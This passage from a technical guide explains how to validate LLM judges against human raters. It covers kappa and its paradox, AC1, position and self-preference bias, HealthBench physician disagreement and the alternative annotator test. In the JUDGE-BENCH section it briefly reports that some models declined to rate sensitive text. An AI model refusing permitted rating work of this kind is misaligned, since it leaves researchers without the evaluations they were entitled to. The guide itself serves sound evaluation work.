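GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another, but this doesn't mean it was a better rater than a person, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always voted with the majority would have agreed with individual raters 90% of the time, the highest rate possible, compared with 85% for GPT-4.

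When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters considered the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points the raters had missed, or they may simply have been persuasive. The same doubt applies to Carter's agreement with his judge at Honeycomb.

### From raw agreement to Cohen's kappa

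Two raters will agree on some outputs by chance, and the number depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement.

Suppose a person fails a share *a* of the outputs and the judge fails a share *b*. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would fail a given output with probability *ab*, and both would pass it with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Chance agreement is the sum:

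*p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, the judge has improved on chance by *p*ₒ − *p*ₑ. The largest possible improvement is 1 − *p*ₑ. Kappa is the first as a share of the second:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The table shows kappa for two invented sets of 200 outputs, both with 85% raw agreement. In each set, the judge and the person fail the same number of outputs.

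| | Half the outputs fail | One in ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, according to the person | 100 | 20 |
| Failures the judge catches | 85 | 5 |
| Failures the judge misses | 15 | 15 |
| False alarms | 15 | 15 |
| Good outputs the judge passes | 85 | 165 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

In the second set, the judge catches only a quarter of the failures, so its kappa is low. A program that passed everything would have a kappa of zero.

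The same formula gives a kappa of 0.70 for GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench, taking chance agreement as 50%. It gives about 0.49 for the 66% agreement that includes ties, taking chance agreement as 33%.

### Kappa when failures are rare

Kappa has a drawback of its own. Take a judge that catches 85% of failures and passes 85% of good outputs. Its raw agreement is 85% however common failures are, but its kappa isn't constant:

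| Share of outputs that fail | Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | Substantial |
| 10% | 0.46 | Moderate |
| 2% | 0.15 | Slight |

The labels in the last column come from Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which calls values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Researchers still use it widely, although Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cutoffs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. In the table, the same judge gets three different labels although its TPR and TNR stay the same. A team that deploys the judge only if kappa exceeds 0.6 would therefore accept it for one product and reject it for another, regardless of how much harm its mistakes do.

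Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which two annotators rated the form of legal summaries. They gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings fell in one category.

Gwet's AC1, a common alternative in such cases, has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For pass/fail verdicts, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' failure rates. This never exceeds 50% and shrinks as failures become rarer, whereas kappa's chance agreement grows. On one set of yes-or-no answers in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), where 11.8% were "yes", kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85.

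AC1 can overstate how good a judge is. In the set of 200 outputs with 20 failures, π is 10%, so chance agreement is 18% and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.18) / 0.82, or about 0.82. That looks excellent, but the judge misses three-quarters of the failures. PABAK, another alternative, fixes chance agreement at 50% and gives 0.70 for both sets of 200, so it does not distinguish the good judge from the bad one.

There is a case for using AC1 to measure how similar two people's labels are overall. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than kappa. It also cites a warning that AC1 is not a drop-in replacement for kappa, because it assumes a different model of chance. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that the Landis and Koch labels don't apply to AC1. A team looking for rare failures should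 report TPR and TNR first, with the number of examples used to calculate each, and treat kappa as a supplement. The team can also use TPR and TNR to correct a measured failure rate for the judge's mistakes, which it can't do with kappa alone.

### The 2026 re-examination

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) reports a much larger test, which collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people was between 79% and 85%, but kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. Kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below raw agreement, depending on the judge.

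Chance explains only part of this drop, because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa includes them. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of the pairs without ties. If both answers were equally likely to win, chance agreement on those pairs would be 50% and kappa would be about 0.70, a drop of 15 points. The reported kappa was 0.51, a drop of 34 points. Ties probably account for the other 19 points or so.

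The results on RewardBench fit this explanation. Each pair there has one chosen and one rejected answer, with no ties, and the average drop was only about 10 points. Norman and colleagues give another reason for the large drop on MT-Bench, but it is mistaken. They say that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when balance lowers it. Two raters who use three verdicts equally often agree by chance 33% of the time, and more often if both favour the same verdict.

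So the re-examination shows that agreement is much weaker once ties count, but not that a third of the published agreement was luck. Some of that weakness comes from the human labels. In the 2023 study, two people agreed on 63% of first questions and 67% of follow-ups, or kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50 if chance agreement is 33%. The best judges of early 2026 may be near the limit of what these labels can measure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but differed widely on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606), whose 350 items have objectively correct answers.

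The researchers used one prompt template and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the same models might do better with reasoning on.

### Position bias and repeatability

A judge has position bias if it tends to choose the answer in a particular position. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which produced pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs and chose whichever answer came first on 30%. Claude-v1 chose whichever came first on 75%. The bias nearly disappeared when one answer was clearly better. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B.

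Counting a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders removes position bias but doubles the number of judge calls. Randomizing the order takes only one call per comparison and balances the bias out over many comparisons, though single verdicts remain unreliable. A pass/fail judge avoids position bias because it grades one output at a time.

Newer judges vary widely in how strongly they favor one position. Norman and colleagues showed every MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time.

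Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the study. Its verdicts had a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs on the same items, where 1 means identical every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still useless, for example if it always chooses the first answer.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar pattern with scores from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave a response the same score three times in a row in 97.3% of cases, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters. It also scored the responses 23 points too high on average. The raters agreed closely with one another, so unreliable human scores don't explain the gap. The judges were small, old models. A stronger judge would probably do better, but a repeatability test wouldn't show whether it did.

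A more consistent judge may not agree with people more often. When Zheng and colleagues added three example judgments to GPT-4's prompt, its consistency between the two orders rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human raters stayed about the same. Repeated runs help estimate the random variation in a score, but checking whether the score is right requires human labels. Those labels can also be wrong. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* points out that kappa doesn't measure whether ratings are correct, and two raters can share a mistake.

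### Length and self-preference

A judge may also prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. The 2023 study tested this on 23 answers that contained numbered lists. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers placed the new version before the original, so every item appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

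Length seems to matter much less now. For all 21 judges in the 2026 test, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. Unlike the 2023 test, this correlation can't isolate the effect of padding, because long answers in ordinary data may also contain useful detail. The 2026 result also came from a single prompt. A team can repeat the 2023 test on its own labelled outputs by padding some that people failed and checking whether the judge now passes them.

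Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model, is harder to test because those answers may be better. In 2023, GPT-4's own answers won 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For Claude-v1 the difference was 25%, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to determine whether the models showed self-preference.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for quality by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments. But a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at grading answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer out of confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this:

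1. Find questions that the judge's model answered worse than a reference model.
2. Measure how strongly the judge prefers its own inferior answer to the reference answer.
3. Replace its answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measure again.
4. Count only the difference as self-preference.

On a set of reading questions, Llama 4 Scout gave an average of 35.3% of its vote to its own wrong answers. Subtracting the share it gave to other models' wrong answers left 6.5 percentage points. Across four reproduced studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

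Other studies from 2026 disagree about self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when judges weren't told whose work they were scoring. Labelling the work as the judge's own raised its score, even if the label was false. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found the bias in rubric-based grading, where it was stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

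The size of the effect probably depends on the task and on how easily a judge can recognise its own style. A product team can adapt Roytburg and colleagues' control for pass/fail verdicts. The team would take outputs that people have failed, some from the judge's own model and some from another, remove any model names, and compare how many of each the judge passes. The failures in both groups should be of the same kind and about equally obvious, or the comparison will measure difficulty instead. This directly checks Husain and Shankar's experience that using the same model for the application and the judge is usually fine.

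### Choosing a measure

Kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, which suits pass/fail verdicts but not all scores. Other data call for other measures.

| What the raters produce | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, from one person and one judge | TPR and TNR, with Cohen's kappa | Kappa depends on how common failures are |
| Ordered grades, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Someone has to choose how much a near miss counts |
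| Labels from several raters, with some missing | Krippendorff's alpha | It can be low when one label dominates, like kappa |
| Categories with one very common label | Gwet's AC1, alongside kappa | It can be high for a judge that misses most failures |
| Numerical scores that should match | Intraclass correlation | It has several versions, which give different results |
| Scores that only need to rank outputs | Spearman or Kendall correlation | They ignore a judge that is always too strict |

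These can diverge widely. Suppose an expert grades four outputs 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge grades them 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.77 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.71 |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.23 |

The correlation is perfect because the judge's grades have the same order and spacing as the expert's. Unweighted kappa is negative because the judge and the expert never give the same grade. Quadratic weights count a disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point gap counts a sixteenth as much as the largest gap on a five-point scale. If the team rejects anything the judge grades below 3, it will wrongly reject the output that the expert graded 3, and the correlation does not show this error. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, therefore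 checks agreement at the pass mark separately from the correlation between scores.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) also found that several weak judges correlated well with human scores. In the study, 54 models compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1, as did three people per answer. Of these models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa. The test compared each judge's average kappa with the kappas between the three people. A judge passed if it was no more than one standard deviation below the human average of 0.801. Three people form only three pairs, so this standard deviation is a rough basis for a pass mark, but kappa clearly showed differences between judges that correlation missed.

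Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that raters actually show with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

The formula works for any number of raters and can give more weight to larger disagreements. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses it for grades from 1 to 5. Intraclass correlation can describe the reliability of either a single rater or a panel's average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator's grades was 0.571, while the intraclass correlation for panel averages was 0.802. A team whose labels come from one expert can't assume they are as reliable as a panel's average.

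With pass/fail data, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) explain in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*. Spearman's correlation, for instance, is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. When there are only two values, ranking just swaps one pair of numbers for another, and Pearson's correlation doesn't change under such rescaling. A report that gives three of these coefficients therefore provides no more evidence than a report that gives one.

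Kappa adds a little information because it falls below the correlation when the judge and the person mark different shares of outputs as failures. For example, the judge with 85% TPR and TNR flags 22% of outputs when only 10% are failures, and it has a correlation of 0.51 and a kappa of 0.46. But neither number shows whether the judge flags too many outputs or too few, so Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the full table of human labels against judge verdicts, or at least precision and recall.

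They also ask researchers to explain how they handled ties and "cannot assess" verdicts. In their example of 100 verdicts, leaving these out gives a raw agreement of 71%, counting them as failures to meet the criterion gives 70%, and treating them as a third category gives 60%. The corresponding kappas are 0.42, 0.39 and 0.37. The two MT-Bench figures, 85% and 66%, also differ because they treat ties differently.

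### Agreement on one task and another

The 2026 re-examination suggests that it is risky for a team to choose a judge from a ranking instead of testing several itself. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth. MT-Bench exaggerates such changes somewhat, because its 21 kappas are so close together that a tiny difference can move a model several places. But Llama's kappa dropped from 0.465 to 0.283, so it was much worse at recognising correct answers than at predicting which ones people would prefer. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, second and first on the three benchmarks.

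JUDGE-BENCH, which is a different project from JudgeBench, covers a wider range of tasks. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, assembled 20 datasets with human ratings and ran 11 models on them, mostly with the instructions that the human raters had received. The results for GPT-4o include these:

| Task | GPT-4o's kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Choosing the answer that follows an instruction | 0.84 |
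| The same task with deliberately misleading answers | 0.58 |
| Checking whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 |
| Rating medical safety | 0.01 |
| Rating the safety of conversations (DICES-990) | −0.24 |

Someone who had tested GPT-4o only on the first task might have trusted it with the last. Part of the difference comes from the human labels, since individual raters on DICES-990 had a kappa of only 0.27 with the combined human verdict. The labels don't explain all of it, though, because on one dataset of conversations about set topics, the corresponding human figure was 0.58 and GPT-4o's was 0.05. Some models also declined to rate sensitive text, which affected the safety results because the researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random one.

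These models are old now, and better ones have probably raised many of the scores. But validity still depends on the task, and *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports this even within a single school subject. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human labels for each task before using it, and the same applies to separate judges within one product. If Honeycomb had one judge for time ranges and another for missing groupings, a good result for the first would be no evidence about the second.

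Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. On the datasets with graded scores, every model in JUDGE-BENCH correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up. A clinic that wants a judge to match its doctors should expect lower agreement than it would get with crowd workers.

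## HealthBench: judging the judge when physicians disagree

Doctors disagree with one another, so it is hard to say how closely an LLM judge should match them. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions, provides unusually detailed evidence on this problem. It compares models rather than testing a single product, but a product team can copy its method, in which experts write criteria for each conversation and an LLM judge checks whether an answer meets them.

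### How HealthBench scores an answer

*Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the 48,562 criteria. Most of the 5,000 conversations are synthetic, written by a language model from kinds of situations that physicians listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from common health searches on Google.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and dangerous advice. The judge decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points available (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*). In this invented example, a parent asks about a baby with a fever.

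| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today | +10 | Yes |
| Lists warning signs | +6 | No |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes |
| Suggests giving the baby aspirin | −8 | Yes |

The score is (10 + 4 − 8) / (10 + 6 + 4), or 30%. An answer that only listed the warning signs would also score 30%, so a clinic would want to see the negative criteria separately.

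A longer answer has more chances to earn points. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a model's HealthBench score rose by about 10 points after medical fine-tuning, while its average answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. Deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 reduced the gain to 4.6 points. HealthBench Professional, a later version with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

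### The grader and the physicians

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge. To check its grading, 186 of the physicians also graded answers, using 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. They gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 items, where an item is one answer paired with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyses these verdicts. Physicians marked the criterion "met" 77% of the time and disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the items.

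OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1. Suppose two raters both say "met" on *a* items, both say "not met" on *b* items, and disagree on *d* items. Then

- F1 for "met" = 2*a* / (2*a* + *d*)
- F1 for "not met" = 2*b* / (2*b* + *d*)
- macro F1 = the average of the two

The average gives both verdicts equal weight, however rare one of them is. It also makes no difference which verdict a team calls "positive".

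We can estimate from the published rates how two typical physicians would grade 1,000 items. They would both say "met" on about 657, both say "not met" on about 118, and disagree on about 225. That gives an F1 score of 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", for a macro F1 of 0.68. Their raw agreement would be 77.5%, and their Cohen's kappa about 0.36. A program that marked everything "met" would have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

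GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. The physicians' own score ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the test's seven themes. *MeditronFO* compares each physician with the others who graded the same item and reports an overall physician score of 0.672. It also reports 0.698 for a newer judge, Gemma-4-31B. Both models therefore agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. GPT-4.1's score may be slightly inflated, because OpenAI had tuned the prompts and the benchmark to that model, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026).

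Two judges that match physicians about equally well can still give very different scores. OpenAI reports a score of 53.0% for its model gpt-oss-120b, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. *MeditronFO* reports 59.9% for the same model at the same reasoning effort with Gemma as the judge, and 69.3% with a smaller Qwen model as the judge. The answers came from separate runs, but the judge is the likely cause of the difference, because Gemma's score is higher even than OpenAI's score for the model at high effort.

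The physicians' check could not have revealed this, because it covered only the 34 general criteria. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on those but more lenient on the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. This is another reason to check a judge separately on each kind of criterion. A team that changes judges should also rescore its old outputs before comparing results.

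### What the physicians disagreed about

Borgohain and Mariathas found that 81.8% of the variation in verdicts depended on the particular item. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between physicians for 2.4%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually harsh or lenient graders did not cause much of the disagreement.

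Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked some conversations as lacking context or ambiguously worded, and others as uncertain because medicine has no settled answer.

| Type of conversation | Items on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

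Physicians can apparently agree on how to respond to a medical question with no settled answer, for instance by explaining that the evidence is mixed. They find it harder to agree on how to respond to someone who has left out their age or what medicines they take. A product team can write a rubric that specifies when the assistant should ask for the missing detail and when it should give general advice.

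That would remove only some of the disagreement, since these categories explained about 3% of the variation between items. Much of the rest may come from physicians who would grade the same item differently on another day, but the amount is unknown because no physician graded the same item twice.

### People as the reference point

If two physicians with the same instructions agree on 78% of items, it makes little sense to reject a judge for agreeing with one of them on only 80%. Researchers usually report human-human agreement next to the judge's agreement with physicians because it shows how much agreement is realistic for a task, which no fixed threshold can do.

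The two figures are often not comparable, though. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared its judges with the majority verdict of five experts. The kappas were between 0.77 and 0.84, each within the range for pairs of experts. But a majority is easier to agree with than an individual, because the experts' separate mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose five experts each independently reach the right pass/fail verdict 85% of the time. Any two of them will agree about 75% of the time, but a sixth expert of the same quality will agree with the majority about 83% of the time. A judge could therefore be somewhat worse than every expert and still appear to match them. To make the comparison fair, a team can leave out one expert at a time and compare both the judge and that expert with the rest.

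Human agreement may also be too low to be a useful target. In *MeditronFO*, clinicians compared pairs of answers on several qualities. The clinicians' kappa with one another on which answer was safer was 0.31, and the judge's kappa with individual clinicians was 0.20. Even if a better judge reached 0.31, a hospital couldn't rely on it to choose the safer answer without first defining "safer" more precisely.

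A judge and a physician can agree on whether an answer meets a criterion even when the criterion is wrong, so checking their agreement doesn't test the criterion itself. Hisada and colleagues had physicians adapt 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria for Japan. Some of the original criteria assumed foreign emergency numbers, medicines or insurance rules, so two raters could agree that an answer that was correct for Japan failed them. On the criteria that the adaptation changed, 17.7% of the judge's verdicts differed between the machine-translated and adapted versions, compared with 7.3% when the researchers graded the same answers again. *GAPS* (2025) makes the broader criticism that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to graded medical evidence.

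It also does not test for missing criteria. If no physician has written a criterion about a particular mistake, an answer can contain that mistake and get full marks from every grader. Judges may also have their own blind spots. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026 and warned that a judge can fail in the same ways as the model it evaluates. In the studies that compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks.

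When ratings are numerical, a judge can agree well with experts on average by giving a rating that none of them would give. Suppose four doctors rate how urgently a patient needs an appointment, from 1 (no hurry) through 3 (next week) to 5 (today). Two say 1 and two say 5. A judge that says 3 is two points from every doctor, while each doctor is on average 2.7 points from the other three. By this measure the judge is the best rater, although no doctor would tell the patient to come in next week.

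### When a label is poorly defined

When a judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, it can also mean that the label is vague and hard for both to apply. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how 14 models reply when a user disputes their answer. A judge running on Llama 3.3 70B labelled each reply by whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim.

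One expert labelled 320 replies, and a second labelled 100 of the same replies independently.

| | Raw agreement | Kappa, four labels | Kappa, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and first expert (320 replies) | 70.9% | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Two experts (100 replies) | 69.0% | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The last column merges "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced". Both kappas rise by a similar amount, which suggests that the experts and the judge often disagreed about how much a model had changed its claim, and less often about whether it had kept it. For example, if a model first says that a medicine is safe and, after a challenge, says that it is safe for most people, one reader could call the claim modified and another could call it maintained but worded more carefully.

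The nearly equal kappas make the judge look better than it was. The two experts gave the same label to 69 of the 100 replies, and the judge matched that label on only 31 of them (44.9%). Even if it had matched the first expert on all 31 remaining replies, it would have agreed with that expert on only 62 of the 100, compared with 69 for the second expert. The judge's overall figure of 70.9% must therefore partly reflect easier replies among the other 220. With the merged labels, the judge matched 85.2% of the labels that the experts shared.

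A team that sees this pattern can clarify the boundary in its rubric, or merge the labels if the distinction doesn't affect any decision. Merging labels only to raise kappa would be a mistake, since a health service might care a lot about whether its assistant adds "for most people". In this study, the finding that models kept their claim in some form in about 83% of replies is more reliable than the split between 65% maintained and 18% modified.

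### The alternative annotator test

None of these comparisons settles whether the judge can replace a human grader. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a rule for this. Three senior physicians graded 159 answers, and the researchers compared each physician with a reference based on the other two. The judge passes if its macro F1 is at least as high as the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet with a small sample, because fewer answers make the interval wider.

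*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that is harder for the judge to pass when the sample is small. The test requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 examples.

1. Leave out one person. For each example, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
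2. Record whether the judge or the person left out had the higher share, or whether they tied.
3. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
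5. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
6. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three physicians and a judge each mark the same 100 answers pass or fail. All four agree on 50 answers. On 12, the judge disagrees with all three physicians. On 29, one physician disagrees with everyone else: Dr A on 8, Dr B on 16 and Dr C on 5. On the last 9, the judge and one physician give one mark and the other two physicians give the opposite, which counts as a tie in every comparison.

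| Physician left out | Judge closer to the other two | Physician closer | Tie | Judge at least as good | Physician at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 8 | 12 | 80 | 88% | 92% |
| Dr B | 16 | 12 | 72 | 88% | 84% |
| Dr C | 5 | 12 | 83 | 88% | 95% |

For the significance test, each answer counts as 1 if the physician was closer, −1 if the judge was, and 0 for a tie. With *d* as the average of these numbers and *s* as their standard deviation,

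*t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*)

For Dr A, *d* is 0.04 and *s* is 0.448. With ε at 0.2, *t* is (0.04 − 0.2) / 0.0448, or about −3.6. A result this low would be very unlikely if Dr A's true advantage were 0.2 or more, so the judge wins against Dr A. It also wins against Dr B and Dr C, and passes the test. With ε at 0.1, it wins only against Dr B and fails the test.

The result therefore depends on a number the team chooses. With the allowance for experts, the judge passes even though Dr A and Dr C matched their colleagues more often than it did. The judge also contradicted the physicians on 12 (19%) of the 62 answers where all three agreed. A clinic should read those 12 answers before it replaces anybody, because they could include a missed emergency.

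Rare failures cause a bigger problem. If the physicians agree that 5 of 100 answers fail and the rest pass, a judge that marks every answer as passing loses on those 5 and ties on the other 95. Its disadvantage of 0.05 is within the allowance of 0.2, so it passes the test without catching any failures. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, and a team can also require a minimum TPR.

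Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with some form of prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. The MT-Bench sample had only 120 items with about two raters each, and the test is hard to pass when the human labels are few or inconsistent, so this result doesn't refute the 2023 finding of human-level agreement on MT-Bench. Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed for features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

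The researchers also prove that the ideal judge for this test gives the majority label or, for numerical ratings, the average. The judge that rated every patient's urgency as 3 would do very well. The test is a reasonable way to decide whether a judge can stand in for one more panel member, but it can't show that the panel is right.

HealthBench's labels don't suit the original test, because different physicians graded different items and 94% of items have only two grades. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to such data. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether the panel's agreement gets meaningfully worse. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real-world comparisons.

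### More than one defensible rating

A majority vote assumes that each item has one correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with items for which a careful rater could defend either verdict. If raters have to choose one, the label doesn't record their doubt.

Suppose five physicians judge whether an answer is cautious enough. Two think it clearly is, one thinks it clearly isn't, and the other two find both verdicts reasonable. The same opinions can then produce a vote of 4 to 1 in favour if the last two choose "yes", or 3 to 2 against if they choose "no".

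Guerdan and colleagues propose a different procedure:

1. Ask raters to select every verdict they consider reasonable, which the researchers call a response set.
2. For each verdict, calculate the share of raters who included it. In the example, this is 80% for "yes" and 60% for "no".
3. Choose a cutoff for treating a verdict as acceptable. At 50%, both are.
4. Compare the judge with these shares or with the acceptable verdicts, and choose the judge that does best on the decision the team will actually use it for, such as which replies to block.

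This can change which judge a team chooses. In a set of 100 answers, 70 might have a clear verdict and 30 might be doubtful, with either verdict reasonable. Judge X gets 10 of the clear ones wrong but matches the physicians' label on every doubtful one. Judge Y gets all the clear ones right but gives the opposite verdict on every doubtful one. Measured against single labels, X scores 90% and Y scores 70%. If either verdict is accepted on the doubtful answers, X still scores 90% but Y scores 100%.

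Guerdan and colleagues tested the idea on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In one comparison, the usual method chose a judge that matched the human decisions 55% of the time, when another judge would have matched 84%. But the original raters had not given response sets, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. The 55% and 84% figures assume a share of 30%. At 20% or less, the usual method chose the best judge. The study shows that the usual method can choose a worse judge when raters' doubts go unrecorded, but not how often this happens.

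With response sets, a rater can mark both verdicts as reasonable on a hard item, in which case the judge can't be wrong. If that happens on 30 of 100 items, even a judge that guesses at random is marked correct on all 30. A team should therefore report how many items allowed both verdicts, and calculate TPR and TNR on the others.

A simpler change is to add a third option, such as "could go either way", to pass and fail. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with this option led to judges as good as those chosen with three ratings per item without it. If a team can collect more labels, three raters per item are a good choice, since going from one to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change the researchers tested. Three raters also always produce a majority on pass/fail items, whereas two can tie. It still makes sense to keep the individual ratings, because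 2–1 and 3–0 votes give the same label, but disagreeing with a 3–0 vote is much stronger evidence that the judge is wrong.

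## Citation checking: correcting an error rate for the judge's mistakes

A team can use an LLM judge that makes mistakes to estimate how often its product fails, if the team knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. An April 2026 study of false citations contains enough detail to show how.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to use web search to write references for 931 scientific papers. The references were in BibTeX, a format with separate fields for author, title, year and so on. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only about half of the references had no errors.

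### Three kinds of wrong field

Code compared each field with bibliographic databases and settled 93.6% of the 23,103 fields as correct or missing. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, sorted the other 1,472 into three groups:

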